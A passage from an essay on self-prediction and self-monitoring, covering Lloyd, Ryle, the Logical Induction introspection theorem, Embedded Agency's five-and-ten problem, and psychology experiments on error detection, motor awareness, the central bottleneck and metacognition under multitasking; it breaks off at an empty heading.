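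Lloyd also claims that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This is plausible for step-by-step simulation, but his proof doesn't show that every prediction takes more work than the decision, and one of his own stories suggests otherwise. For years he had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu for a long time, and ordered the same half plate of chiles rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. Presumably she remembered his past orders rather than simulating his deliberations, and he could have predicted his order the same way.

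In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) object to using results about computing speed to explain free will. They imagine that scientists scan a cook and his apartment one evening and lock the scan in a safe with a computer, which simulates what he will make for breakfast. A fast computer would finish before he gets up and a slow one after he has eaten, but both would get the same answer. Krumm and Müller argue that whether he chose freely can't depend on the computer's speed. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts and feelings to get the answer. They conjecture that predicting the results of most computations requires a similar kind of reproduction, but they have not been able to prove it.

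Their objection seems right about free will, but speed does matter for monitoring. If the cook is about to burn an omelette, a perfect simulation won't help him save it if it finishes after the omelette has burned.

Monitoring rarely requires simulation. A machine can record each step of its work as it goes, instead of calculating what the step must have been. If each entry takes one step to write, after 100 steps the machine has done 50 steps of work and has a record of all 50. It runs at half speed, but it never falls further behind. The record omits the 50 steps spent writing. If the machine tried to record those too, it would end up like the singing-master, writing entries about entries and never getting to its second step of work.

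### Doing the opposite of what one predicts

A person can behave like Lloyd's contrarian program. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee has resolved to have whichever one she predicts she won't. If she predicts tea, she has coffee, and vice versa, so she can't predict her choice correctly, however well she knows herself.

Lloyd credits two earlier writers with related ideas. He reports that the philosopher Karl Popper suggested in 1950 that paradoxes like Gödel's could prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. Kurt Gödel had constructed a mathematical statement that in effect means "this statement has no proof". Lloyd also cites Donald MacKay, who suggested in 1960 that free will arises from a kind of logical indeterminacy.

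In 1949 Ryle argued that predicting one's own actions is difficult even for people who aren't inclined to defy their predictions. Making a prediction is part of a person's state of mind just before she acts and can therefore affect what she does. But she can't take the prediction into account while making it, so it always leaves out at least one fact that may be relevant. Ryle compares her to a swimmer trying to overtake the waves he sends ahead of himself. He adds that other people may still be able to predict what she will do, and that she may be able to explain it afterwards.

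The case of the tea and coffee has the same limits. If a friend predicts that the woman will have coffee and seals the prediction in an envelope, the friend may well be right. Her resolution can make the prediction fail only if she reads it first, so what she will drink is knowable. The problem arises only when the person choosing learns of the prediction and reacts against it, which most of us don't do. A driver who predicts that she will stop at the next red light usually does stop, and if she has already decided to, she knows this from her intention and doesn't need to simulate herself.

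Even a prediction that changes what the agent does can be correct, if the agent allows for the change. Suppose a student works less when she expects a long day, so that if she predicts p hours of work, she does 9 − p/2. If she predicts 8 hours, she does 5, and if she predicts 4, she does 7. But if she predicts 6, she does 6. Mathematicians call 6 a fixed point because the formula gives 6 back. Ryle was right that making a prediction adds a new fact that could upset it, but a student who knows how she reacts can choose the prediction that her reaction makes true. The woman choosing a drink has no fixed point, because she can predict only tea or coffee, and either prediction leads her to choose the other.

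### What a reasoner can know about its own probabilities

Probabilities allow values between true and false. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an ideal reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it sees more proofs and thinks longer. The reasoner works like a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's probability. Simulated traders buy shares that look cheap and sell those that look expensive, and the reasoner sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit them.

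The reasoner is itself a computer program, so some mathematical statements are about what it does. One example is the statement that on day 1,000 it will give the twin prime conjecture a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The introspection theorem in *Logical Induction* concerns statements like these. Take a series of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can efficiently write out, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability that the reasoner gives to φₙ on day n. Choose lower and upper thresholds aₙ and bₙ, and safety margins δₙ that shrink towards zero. (All of these have to be suitably computable.) Then there are error terms εₙ, which also shrink towards zero, such that on every day n:

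- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between the thresholds by more than the margin δₙ, the reasoner gives a probability above 1 − εₙ to the statement that Pₙ(φₙ) is between them.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the thresholds by more than the margin, it gives that statement a probability below εₙ.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8, and it is late enough that both the margin and the error are 0.01. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it is at least 99 per cent sure that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. If it gives the statement 0.9, it is at least 99 per cent sure that the probability is outside that range. If it gives 0.605, the theorem guarantees nothing, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of a threshold. The theorem also guarantees little about early days, because the reasoner has to learn how its own probabilities behave.

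The reasoner has this knowledge on the same day that it assigns the probabilities. So an agent can know, at least approximately, what it currently believes, and Minsky's claim that a mind can only consult records of its earlier thoughts is not a truth of logic.

The margins are necessary because some statements refer to their own probability. One such statement is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.8 on day n. If the reasoner were sure that the probability was below 0.8, it would be sure that the statement was true and would give it a probability close to 1, contradicting its belief about the probability. Being sure that the probability was 0.8 or more would also lead to a contradiction, because the reasoner would then be sure that the statement was false and would give it a probability close to 0.

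*Logical Induction* proves that when each day's statement is that its own probability that day is below 0.8, the reasoner's probability for these statements approaches 0.8 as the days go by. Traders would buy shares in the statement if the price were clearly below 80 cents and sell if it were clearly above, so the price settles so close to 80 cents that they can't tell which side it is on. On a late enough day, the reasoner is therefore almost certain that its probability is between 0.79 and 0.81, but only about 80 per cent sure that it is below 0.8.

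The reasoner finds its prices much as the student finds her six hours, by looking for a fixed point, which is a set of prices that is still right once the traders have reacted to it. Such a point exists because a small change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in what the traders buy or sell. An agent that acted differently as soon as its probability crossed 0.8 might have no fixed point, like the woman with her tea and coffee.

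This doesn't refute Ryle. The reasoner's belief about a probability has a probability of its own, which the reasoner can also have beliefs about, and so on. At each level, it can learn to be approximately right about the probabilities it holds that same day. But on any given day it has considered only finitely many statements, so there is always a level it has not reached.

The theorem also covers only the probabilities, not the process that produces them. The reasoner can know that it gives a statement a probability of 0.7 without knowing which traders pushed the price there. Similarly, the woman adding a column may know that she is fairly confident of her total without knowing what made her confident.

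The reasoner's knowledge of its future beliefs is limited in a similar way. *Logical Induction* shows that its current probability for a statement is close to the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. If it could foresee becoming more confident tomorrow, it would already be more confident today. So it may expect to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. Ryle similarly remarks that he cannot prepare himself for his next thought.

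### An agent smaller than its world

The reasoner in *Logical Induction* only has to form beliefs. An agent also has to choose actions in a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, informally surveys the problems this raises for theories of rational choice. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world and is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her decisions are among the facts about the world she is trying to understand.

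If Emmy knows too much about her own decisions, she may find it hard to make them. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it can prove that this would bring more, and otherwise takes the ten. This procedure can go wrong because of the claim "If the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing."

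Suppose the claim has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the five dollars. The claim will then be true, because the agent gets five duly promised dollars and never takes the ten. Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, so it is true that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if the claim has a proof, the claim is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever one can prove this about a claim, one can also prove the claim itself. So the agent, given enough time, proves the claim and takes the five dollars.

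Knowing its own program has made the agent choose worse. This resembles disruption, but more processing power wouldn't help, because the agent would only find the proof sooner. The problem depends on how the agent reasons about choices it won't make, and a different design might avoid it. *Embedded Agency* considers making the agent a little uncertain about what it will do, but finds that this often fails. The agent might think that it would take the ten dollars only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid the ten because it doesn't want damaged circuits. Making the agent occasionally try each option works better because it can learn from what happens, but it must face similar choices many times.

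Emmy has the same problem as the four-bit record in the ten-bit machine. Because she is part of the world, she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. This undermines the standard way of learning from evidence, which starts with complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Alexei can learn this way because he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, but Emmy doesn't have room for even one complete hypothesis about her world. The truth is therefore not among the possibilities she considers, and many mathematical guarantees about learning assume that it is.

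Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent like Emmy has to reason in some other way. She can use simplified models at several levels of detail. The packing robot, for example, might represent its gripper as something that slips on damp cardboard, with no information about the rubber or the motor. That is enough to steady most boxes. If the gripper starts to slip on dry cardboard as well, the robot needs a more detailed model and may have to leave out something else to make room for it. Demski and Garrabrant list how an agent should move between such levels as an open problem.

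## Monitoring that runs alongside action in people

An agent without the capacity to hold a complete model of itself can still check one feature of an action while performing it. People do this, usually without noticing, when they reach for a cup.

### The comparator

If you push gently on the side of your eye through the eyelid, the scene seems to jump. When your eye muscles turn the eye just as far, the scene seems still, although the image slides across the retina in both cases. The usual explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the eye muscles and uses the copy to predict how the image will move. When a finger moves the eye, there is no such command, so the brain doesn't predict the image's movement.

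This arrangement is a comparator, a mechanism that checks the predicted result of an action against the actual one and signals a mismatch. *Measuring Conscious Monitoring and Metacognition of Motor Performance* (Oancea, 2024) describes how it could guide a reach. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup half a metre in front of her. The reach takes half a second and, for simplicity, her hand moves at a steady speed.

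1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm and keeps a copy.
2. A forward model, which is an internal model of how the arm responds to commands, uses the copy to predict the hand's path. After 0.2 seconds, the hand should be 20 centimetres along a straight line to the cup.
3. Signals from her eyes, joints and muscles carry information about where the hand actually was. If they take 0.1 seconds to arrive, the signals that arrive at 0.3 seconds are about the hand's position at 0.2 seconds.
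4. The comparator sets these signals against the prediction for 0.2 seconds. The hand had gone 20 centimetres forward, as predicted, but was 2 centimetres too far left. That difference is the error signal.
5. If the hand has kept drifting at the same rate, it is now 3 centimetres too far left, with 20 centimetres to go. A new command moves it 3 centimetres to the right over the remaining distance. Without the correction, it would miss the cup by 5 centimetres.

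The fourth step works only if the brain has kept the earlier prediction. If the comparator used the prediction for 0.3 seconds instead, the hand would appear to be 10 centimetres behind, and the correction would push it forward even though it was on schedule. The forward model can also make up for the delay Minsky pointed out by estimating how far the hand has moved in the meantime.

Correcting some errors doesn't require feedback from the arm. The brain could also compare the predicted path with the goal and, if the path would end beside the cup, change the command before the hand had gone far.

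The error signal indicates only that the hand is 2 centimetres too far left. The signal would be the same if someone had nudged the woman's elbow or her sleeve had caught on the table. If she reaches smoothly for someone else's cup, there is no error signal, because her hand goes where the command should take it.

### Errors that people correct at once

People also correct wrong choices very quickly. Rabbitt (1966) timed people as they responded to a continuous series of signals, in one task with four possible responses and two with ten. They corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent responses that were right the first time. They can't have waited to see that they were wrong and then made the whole choice again, because that would have taken longer than an ordinary response.

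This doesn't prove that anything detected the errors. The errors were also 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than correct responses, so many of them may have been premature. If the person was still working out the answer when her finger moved, the right response could have followed a moment later without any check. However, Rabbitt also found that the first correct response after a correction was slower than usual, which is hard to explain if nothing in the person had registered the error.

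Recordings of brain activity provide more direct evidence. In 1993, the psychologist William Gehring and colleagues showed people rows of letters such as SSHSS and asked them to squeeze with the left or right hand depending on the middle letter. When people used the wrong hand, electrodes on the scalp picked up a negative voltage over the middle of the frontal cortex. It began at about the time the muscles of the wrong hand became active and peaked about 100 milliseconds later. A group in Dortmund had independently found the same response, which researchers now call the error-related negativity. In Gehring's experiment, it was larger when people were trying to be accurate than when they were trying to be fast. When it was large, people squeezed less hard with the wrong hand and were more likely to correct themselves.

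The brain response starts too early to depend on seeing or feeling the result of the movement. Gehring and colleagues explained it with a comparator, which checks a copy of the command for the actual response against the correct response. Nick Yeung, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a simpler explanation in 2004. After a premature error, the brain is still preparing the right response while the wrong one is under way, and a monitor could detect that two incompatible responses are active without determining which is correct. In both explanations the monitoring overlaps with the action, but in the second it provides even less information than the woman's error signal, which at least gives a direction.

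Researchers also disagree about whether the response requires awareness of the error. Luu, Flaisch and Tucker (2000), in *Medial frontal cortex in action monitoring*, state that it occurs only when people are aware of making an error. In their experiment, people had to answer before a deadline, and the later they were, the larger the response. We would expect this if awareness mattered, since a very late answer is more obviously an error than a slightly late one. But lateness and awareness increased together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the response larger.

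In a 2001 study, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a spot that appeared on one side of a screen. People often glanced at the spot first, corrected themselves at once and then reported that they had made no mistake. The error-related negativity, an early brain response to errors, followed these glances as well as the ones people noticed. A later positive voltage, which typically peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after an error, was much larger when they noticed. Later studies disagree about whether the early response is somewhat weaker for unnoticed errors, but if it occurs after them at all, it can't require awareness. Some of these errors might not have been truly unnoticed, however, because people gave their reports after each attempt and might have briefly noticed the glance, then forgotten it.

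### Slips in speech and typing

The Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt studied how speakers catch their own mistakes. He asked people to describe patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, and in 1983 he published an analysis of 959 places where they had corrected themselves. He concluded that speakers stop as soon as they detect a problem, even in the middle of a word. One speaker had said only the "v" of "vertical" before switching to "horizontal".

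To stop that early because of what she heard, the speaker would have had to recognise the wrong word from its first sound and then halt her speech. Recognising a word and halting each take about a fifth of a second, so she would have said more of the word before she stopped. Levelt therefore argued that speakers can catch a mistake in inner speech, before they say it aloud. In his theory, they do this with the same system they use to understand other people.

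A monitor like this can do more than a comparator for reaching. Levelt's speakers sometimes repaired a phrase that was true but unclear, such as "the dot" when they meant the blue one of several. This requires considering what the listener will understand. But the monitor also misses many errors. Levelt's speakers corrected fewer than half of the wrong colour names they produced, though they may have noticed some of the others and let them pass.

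Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump showed in 2010 that a person's fast and slow checks on their own actions can disagree. They asked skilled typists to type words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked about their errors, the typists mostly went by the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and accepting blame for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed down only after real errors, including the ones the computer had hidden, and not after the inserted ones.

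So something in the typists had registered which keystrokes were wrong, and it affected their typing but not their answers. The typists had no brain damage, but this gap between what they registered and what they reported resembles the one in blindsight. It was reasonable for them to rely on the screen, because a normal screen shows what the fingers have done. But it means asking people what they did can be a poor test of what they monitored.

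### What people know about their own movements

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, found a similar gap in a much simpler task. Thirteen people drew lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so people had to move the hand the other way to make the line look straight, and they consistently did. With a line 20 centimetres long, a 10-degree correction puts the hand about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

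After each trial, participants indicated which way their hand had gone by choosing one of several lines drawn at different angles on a card. They greatly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 misjudged even the direction. They also did badly in a second session, when they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed, so the card did not cause the errors.

Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since four people did get the direction right. People also answered only after the movement, so some might have felt their hand veer and then forgotten.

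A 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues avoids some of this problem because people were asked to call out as soon as they noticed a change. They reached for one of several upright rods, and sometimes the light marking the target switched to a different rod as the hand started to move. The hand began to change course about 300 milliseconds before the call. Part of that interval is the time it takes to make a sound, but it seems unlikely that people first noticed the switch and then decided to correct the movement.

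Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, conclude from a review of such research that people are mainly aware of what they intend. As long as they reach the goal, they learn nothing about the details of the movement, even when it needed large corrections. This fits Anscombe's view that people know what they are doing from their intentions. The people at the tablet knew that they were drawing a straight line on the screen, but not how their hand was doing it.

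"Nothing" is probably too strong. Oancea describes a 2023 experiment by Michael Pereira and colleagues in which people used a joystick to move a cursor towards a target. Sometimes the cursor veered off course and they had to correct it. After each trial they said whether this had happened and how sure they were. They often corrected a deviation and then failed to report it. But their confidence predicted whether their answer was right about as well when they reported no deviation as when they reported one. Some information about the movement therefore affected how sure they felt, even when it wasn't enough to change their answer.

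Oancea's experiment tested whether people know some parts of a movement better than others. Fifty people each made 360 reaches for targets about 50 centimetres away. After each reach, they saw two paths on the screen: their own and a version of it altered by 1.1 to 6.8 centimetres at the start, middle or end. They had to pick out their own path and say how confident they were.

People were correct 64 per cent of the time when the change was at the start, 71 per cent when it was in the middle and 70 per cent when it was at the end. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Even with the largest change, which put the false path nearly 7 centimetres out, they averaged only 82 per cent. If we assume that people either recognised their path or guessed, they were guessing on more than a third of those trials. They were more confident when they were right, though, so they had some sense of how accurate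 their judgements were.

Oancea had expected people to do better at the start and end than in the middle. She suggests that planning the movement leaves less attention for the position of the hand at the start. But people saw the paths only after they had finished the reach and brought the hand back, so her experiment can't rule out that they noticed the start and then remembered it less well.

A judgement made after an action may still depend on information gathered during it. In the experiments in *When the Brain Times Itself*, a thesis on how people and rats judge their own timing, participants tried to produce an interval of a certain length and then judged, without feedback, how far off they had been. Both species could do this. In people, brain activity before the action ended already carried information about how well their judgement would match their real error, and people whose brain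 activity did so more reliably also judged more precisely. The thesis used a machine-learning program to extract this information, so we can't be sure that the brain uses it in the same way. But the link between brain activity and precision makes it more likely that people's judgement began to form while they were still acting.

### Actions that people cannot report

A driver on a familiar road may arrive home without remembering the last few turns. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, a study from Hal Blumenfeld's laboratory at Yale, Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a similar lapse with a sliding-block puzzle. Players moved blocks out of the way to free a red one while trying to remember as much as they could of a video playing in the background. From time to time the board vanished. In half of these cases, players were asked 2 to 8 seconds later to pick their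 last move from four options and rate their confidence. They had three seconds to choose, which discouraged them from working out the move from the position of the blocks.

The study counted a move as "aware" if the player identified it correctly and her confidence was in the top quarter of her ratings for that session, and as "unaware" if she got it wrong and her confidence was in the bottom quarter. Among the 67 players in the analysis, high-confidence answers were right 90.8 per cent of the time and low-confidence answers 31.7 per cent, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. A player who was aware of one move was also more likely to be aware of the three quizzed moves before it and the two after it, a stretch of about four and a half minutes.

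Jin and colleagues wanted to settle an old dispute between Wundt, who thought we are aware of an action because our own mind produces it, and James, who thought we are aware of it through the sensations it causes. Scalp recordings from 57 players gave some support to both views. When players were aware of a move, the recordings showed a larger voltage linked to starting a movement about 100 milliseconds before they confirmed the move, and a larger voltage linked to touch about 120 milliseconds afterwards. Jin and colleagues conclude that awareness of action depends on both producing the action and sensing its effects, as well as on how alert the person is.

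The timing of the measurements leaves room for doubt about this answer, which they call definitive. They measured from when the player pressed the space bar to confirm a move. By then, she had already selected the block with the mouse and moved it with the keys, so the sensations James had in mind could have begun. When Jin and colleagues measured from the selection of the block instead, they found no significant difference between aware and unaware moves. The recordings therefore don't show that awareness of a move starts before the move does.

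Players may also have been aware of their moves and quickly forgotten them. The longer they waited for the quiz, the less often they counted as aware. Jin and colleagues argue that forgetting is unlikely to explain the differences in brain activity, because these appeared within a fraction of a second of the move and were similar after short and long waits. But weak brain activity at the time of a move could also leave a weak memory that fades sooner, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out rapid forgetting. So the study shows that someone can select a block, move it and confirm the move, and a few seconds later be unable to say what she did, but not that she was unaware of it at the time.

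### Mismatches and reasons

Whichever explanation is right, the player could still guide her mouse to the block, and a driver who can't remember the last few turns must have kept correcting the steering. These checks can run without the person considering whether the action is a good idea. Suppose a typist is copying a letter that says a payment is due on 13 June, although the contract says 30 June. If her finger slips and she types 14, she may slow down before she has looked at the screen. If she types 13, comparing what she meant to type with what she typed won't reveal that the date is wrong, because the two match.

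An engineer could add a second check that compares the dates in the letter with those in the contract. But that check would rely on the contract being right, just as the first relied on the letter. The engineer could keep adding checks, but each would detect only departures from a standard that it didn't test. Korsgaard uses "reflection" to mean asking whether the standard is a good one, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people have a fast check that does this.

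Levelt's speakers came closest when they realised in mid-sentence that "the dot" was too vague. They were judging their words by whether the listener would understand. But they were more likely to finish a word that was merely unclear than one that was wrong, and they had to interrupt the sentence and go back to add "blue". The repair is therefore more like Schön's pause over his gate than the woman's correction on the way to the cup, which she makes without stopping her hand.

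## When monitoring and action need the same resource

A speaker who goes back to add "blue" has to pause her description of the pattern. This may be because choosing the next words and judging the last ones both need a stage of thinking that can handle only one task at a time. If so, Comte was right that thinking and observing one's thinking compete, but they compete only because of how human brains work.

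### The central bottleneck

Psychologists study this limit by giving people two quick tasks, one after the other. In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys with her left hand. Then she sees a plus or minus sign and presses one of two keys with her right hand. If the sign comes long after the tone, she responds to both quickly. If it comes soon after, she usually responds to the tone as fast as before, but her response to the sign is much slower. Bryce and Bratzke (2017), in *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, note that this delay, called the psychological refractory period, can be as long as half a second.

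The usual explanation, which the psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed in 1994, divides each task into three stages. The person identifies the tone or sign in the perceptual stage, chooses a response in the central stage, and carries it out in the motor stage. The perceptual and motor stages of one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but the central stage can serve only one task at a time, which makes it a central bottleneck.

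Let the tone be task 1 and the sign task 2, and let SOA (short for stimulus onset asynchrony) be the time between the start of the tone and the start of the sign. The time from the sign to her response is then

max(A₁ + B₁ − SOA, A₂) + B₂ + C₂.

The central stage finishes processing the tone at time A₁ + B₁ after the tone starts, which is A₁ + B₁ − SOA after the sign appears. Identifying the sign takes A₂ from when it appears. The person can't start choosing her response to the sign until she has identified it and the central stage is free, so the formula takes the larger of A₁ + B₁ − SOA and A₂.

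Suppose that A₁ and A₂ are both 100 milliseconds, B₁ is 250, B₂ is 150 and C₂ is 100.

- If the gap is 50 milliseconds, A₁ + B₁ − SOA is 300, which is more than 100. She responds after 300 + 150 + 100 = 550 milliseconds.
- If the gap is 500 milliseconds, A₁ + B₁ − SOA is −150, which means that the central stage was already free when the sign appeared. She responds after 100 + 150 + 100 = 350 milliseconds.

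With the short gap, she has identified the sign after 100 milliseconds, but the central stage is busy with the tone for another 200. It can't start processing the sign until then, which accounts for the 200-millisecond difference.

The model also predicts that blurring the sign will slow her response only when the gap is long. If the sign takes 150 milliseconds to identify instead of 100, her response with the long gap takes 400 milliseconds instead of 350. With the short gap, it still takes 550, because she does the extra work while the sign would have been waiting anyway. In an earlier experiment that Bryce and Bratzke describe, making the sign harder to see did slow people more when the gap was long.

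### Sharing instead of waiting

A rival view is that the central stage can work on both tasks at once, but more slowly. Suppose it divides its capacity equally. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, it starts on the tone at 100 milliseconds and on the sign at 150, then works on both at half speed until it finishes with the sign at 450. The person responds to the sign at 550 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds after it appeared. The central stage finishes with the tone at 500 milliseconds instead of 350.

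If people share capacity equally, they should respond to the tone more slowly when the sign follows it closely. In most experiments they don't, which favours the bottleneck, but someone who gave nearly all her capacity to the tone would produce the same result. In the earlier experiment that Bryce and Bratzke describe, people did respond to the tone slightly more slowly when the gap was short.

If there is a bottleneck, a check that needs the central stage must wait for the action or make the action wait. If capacity is shared, the check and the action can overlap, but each slows the other. Checking uses central capacity in both cases. In the example, the central stage finishes its work on both tasks at 500 milliseconds whether or not it shares its capacity.

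### Monitoring as the second task

*Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* suggests that acting while keeping track of how well one is doing may be a form of dual-tasking. Suppose the woman adding a column needs the central stage for 600 milliseconds to add each number and for 200 milliseconds to check that she hasn't skipped a row. If she checks after every number, twenty rows take her 16 seconds instead of 12. If she checks after every fifth number, they take only 12.8 seconds, but she may not notice a skipped row until several rows later.

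If adding and monitoring both need a central stage that handles only one of them at a time, a person can still monitor her adding while she adds. She has to alternate between the two, and something has to store the information for each check until the central stage is free.

But some checks don't seem to need the central stage, since people can correct a reach before they can say that anything has changed. How much monitoring competes with action depends on which kinds of monitoring need that stage, which we can learn only from experiments.

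### Whether monitoring suffers

In most of these experiments, people make a judgement and then rate their confidence in it. If they monitor themselves well, they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. But this difference also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who can barely see the stimulus has little information to base her confidence on, so her ratings may match her accuracy less closely even if her monitoring is just as good.

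To correct for this, researchers compare two numbers. The first is d′, which measures how well people can tell two stimuli apart. If a target can appear on the left or right,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often the person says "right" when the target is on the right, and the false alarm rate is how often she says it when the target is on the left. The function z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If her hit rate is 84 per cent and her false alarm rate is 16 per cent, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

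The other number, meta-d′, is the d′ an ideal rater would need to give confidence ratings as informative as hers. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means her ratings are as informative as they could be, given how well she did the task. If her d′ is 2 and her M-ratio is 0.5, her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal rater whose d′ is 1.

In *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm* (2020), Konishi, Compain and colleagues used the M-ratio in four experiments with 87 people. Each display had 100 white dots drifting up or down and 100 red and blue ones. People judged which way the white dots were moving, whether there were more red or blue dots, or both, and rated their confidence in each answer. Doing both tasks made people slower, and it made them worse at judging the colours but not the movement. Their confidence ratings were no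 less accurate, though, as their M-ratio did not change reliably for movement and rose from about 0.69 to about 0.86 for colour.

Konishi and colleagues tested several explanations for this rise, such as slower responses and greater motivation, but none accounted for it. The rise may not mean that people monitored themselves better, because the M-ratio also goes up when d′ falls and meta-d′ falls by a smaller proportion, even though the ratings have become less informative. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, warn against mistaking such a rise for better monitoring. In their first experiment, 66 people named the colour in which a word was printed. When the word was the name of a different colour, d′ fell sharply while meta-d′ did not fall reliably, so the M-ratio rose. However, Konishi and colleagues also found no decline in monitoring when they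 used a measure of confidence that doesn't divide by d′.

*Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* (Konishi, Berberian and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same laboratory, did find that people judged their own performance less accurately when multitasking. The three tasks were to keep a mouse cursor on a moving dot, tell angry space invaders from friendly ones, and press a key whenever a spoken digit matched the one two places earlier. After each round of 12 to 21 seconds, participants estimated how well they had done. Their estimates were less accurate for every task when they did all three together.

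People kept the cursor on the moving dot 43 per cent of the time when that was their only task and 45 per cent of the time when they did all three tasks. But 14 of the 17 people in the analysis judged their tracking less accurately when they did all three. Since their performance hadn't suffered, the loss of accuracy wasn't just a side effect of doing the task badly. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

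### Holding information and working on it

*Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2015) helps explain the difference. In two experiments, people memorised one or four letters and mentally put them in alphabetical order. Meanwhile, they saw two noisy patches for 33 milliseconds, said which one contained a striped pattern, and rated their confidence. Then they answered a question about the letters, such as whether the third letter in alphabetical order was T.

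Some sets of four letters were already nearly in alphabetical order, such as FGKJ, while others were badly scrambled, such as TMLS. With one letter, the average M-ratio, which measures how well people monitored their judgements, was 0.74 in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. With four letters that were nearly in order, it was 0.71 in both. With four scrambled letters, it fell to 0.54 and 0.46, although people were no worse at finding the striped pattern than when the letters were nearly in order. So rearranging letters seemed to impair this monitoring, but remembering them did not.

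One weakness is that people answered questions about scrambled letters just as quickly and accurately as those about letters that were nearly in order, so nothing except the confidence ratings suggested that the scrambled letters were harder. The trials that Maniscalco and Lau analysed also included only about 50 to 100 scrambled sets per person, which is not many for estimating an M-ratio.

Still, the result fits the bottleneck model. Holding four memorised letters in mind may need little from the central stage, but putting them in order requires a series of small decisions. The spoken digits in the triple task made similar demands, because people had to update and compare them every second and a half. In the dot experiments, people gave their answers and ratings one at a time, after the dots had disappeared, so the central stage may have been free when they needed it to rate their confidence.

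The tasks also differed in what people had to judge. Confidence in a single answer may depend on information that the decision itself produces. Konishi and colleagues suggest that some of this information is registered early and can be used later without effort. Estimating how long a cursor stayed on a dot over 15 seconds is harder, because a person has to keep noticing how she is doing and combine those observations. Other tasks could plausibly interfere more with this kind of judgment.

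If this explanation is right, a signal about how well an action is going might remain even when a person can't report it accurately. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, a second task that involved reading other people's mental states made people's confidence ratings less accurate but did not affect a gambling measure of their confidence. Similarly, the typists' fingers slowed down after errors they didn't report. However, the researchers acknowledge that any second task might have had the same effect on the ratings, so the result doesn't show that monitoring oneself and understanding others depend on the same ability.

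Not every study fits this pattern. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* found that extra demands on memory did not affect how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. But their confidence tracked their accuracy poorly to begin with, so there was little room for the tracking to get worse.

In their second experiment, Guzda and colleagues studied whether people could monitor their own movements while doing another task. They recorded muscle activity while 47 people pressed a key with the left or right hand. Sometimes the wrong hand began to respond before the correct hand pressed its key, and people rated how sure they were that this had happened. They were surer when the wrong hand had been more active and when they had taken longer to correct it. Both relationships were weaker on trials where people also had to report the position of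 a line, so the extra task seems to have made it harder for them to report what their hands had done. But they gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have forgotten the false start.

### Whether people make the effort

People might also monitor themselves badly because they don't think it is worth the effort. *Metacognition is mentally demanding*, a conference presentation by Matthews, Kikumoto and colleagues (2024), describes three experiments in which people could earn more reward by giving more precise confidence ratings. People gave up some of the reward to avoid the extra precision. Matthews and colleagues also found that rewarding accurate ratings reduced a common error, in which people's confidence about one task influences their ratings of an unrelated task soon after.

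When people are busy, their monitoring may decline partly because they choose to put their effort elsewhere, which would be reasonable if the extra accuracy gained them nothing. But lack of reward is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies by Konishi's group. In the dot experiments, some people could earn a bonus for accurate ratings and others received a fixed payment, and monitoring did not decline in either group.

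Judging one's own confidence ratings may take little extra effort. In Zheng (2023), people made a decision, rated their confidence in it as high or low, and then rated their confidence in that rating. The last rating took no additional effort. But the two ratings together gave the same results as a single rating on a four-point scale. People may therefore have been giving a more precise answer to the same question, not making the kind of comment on a comment that Ryle described.

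### Whether action suffers

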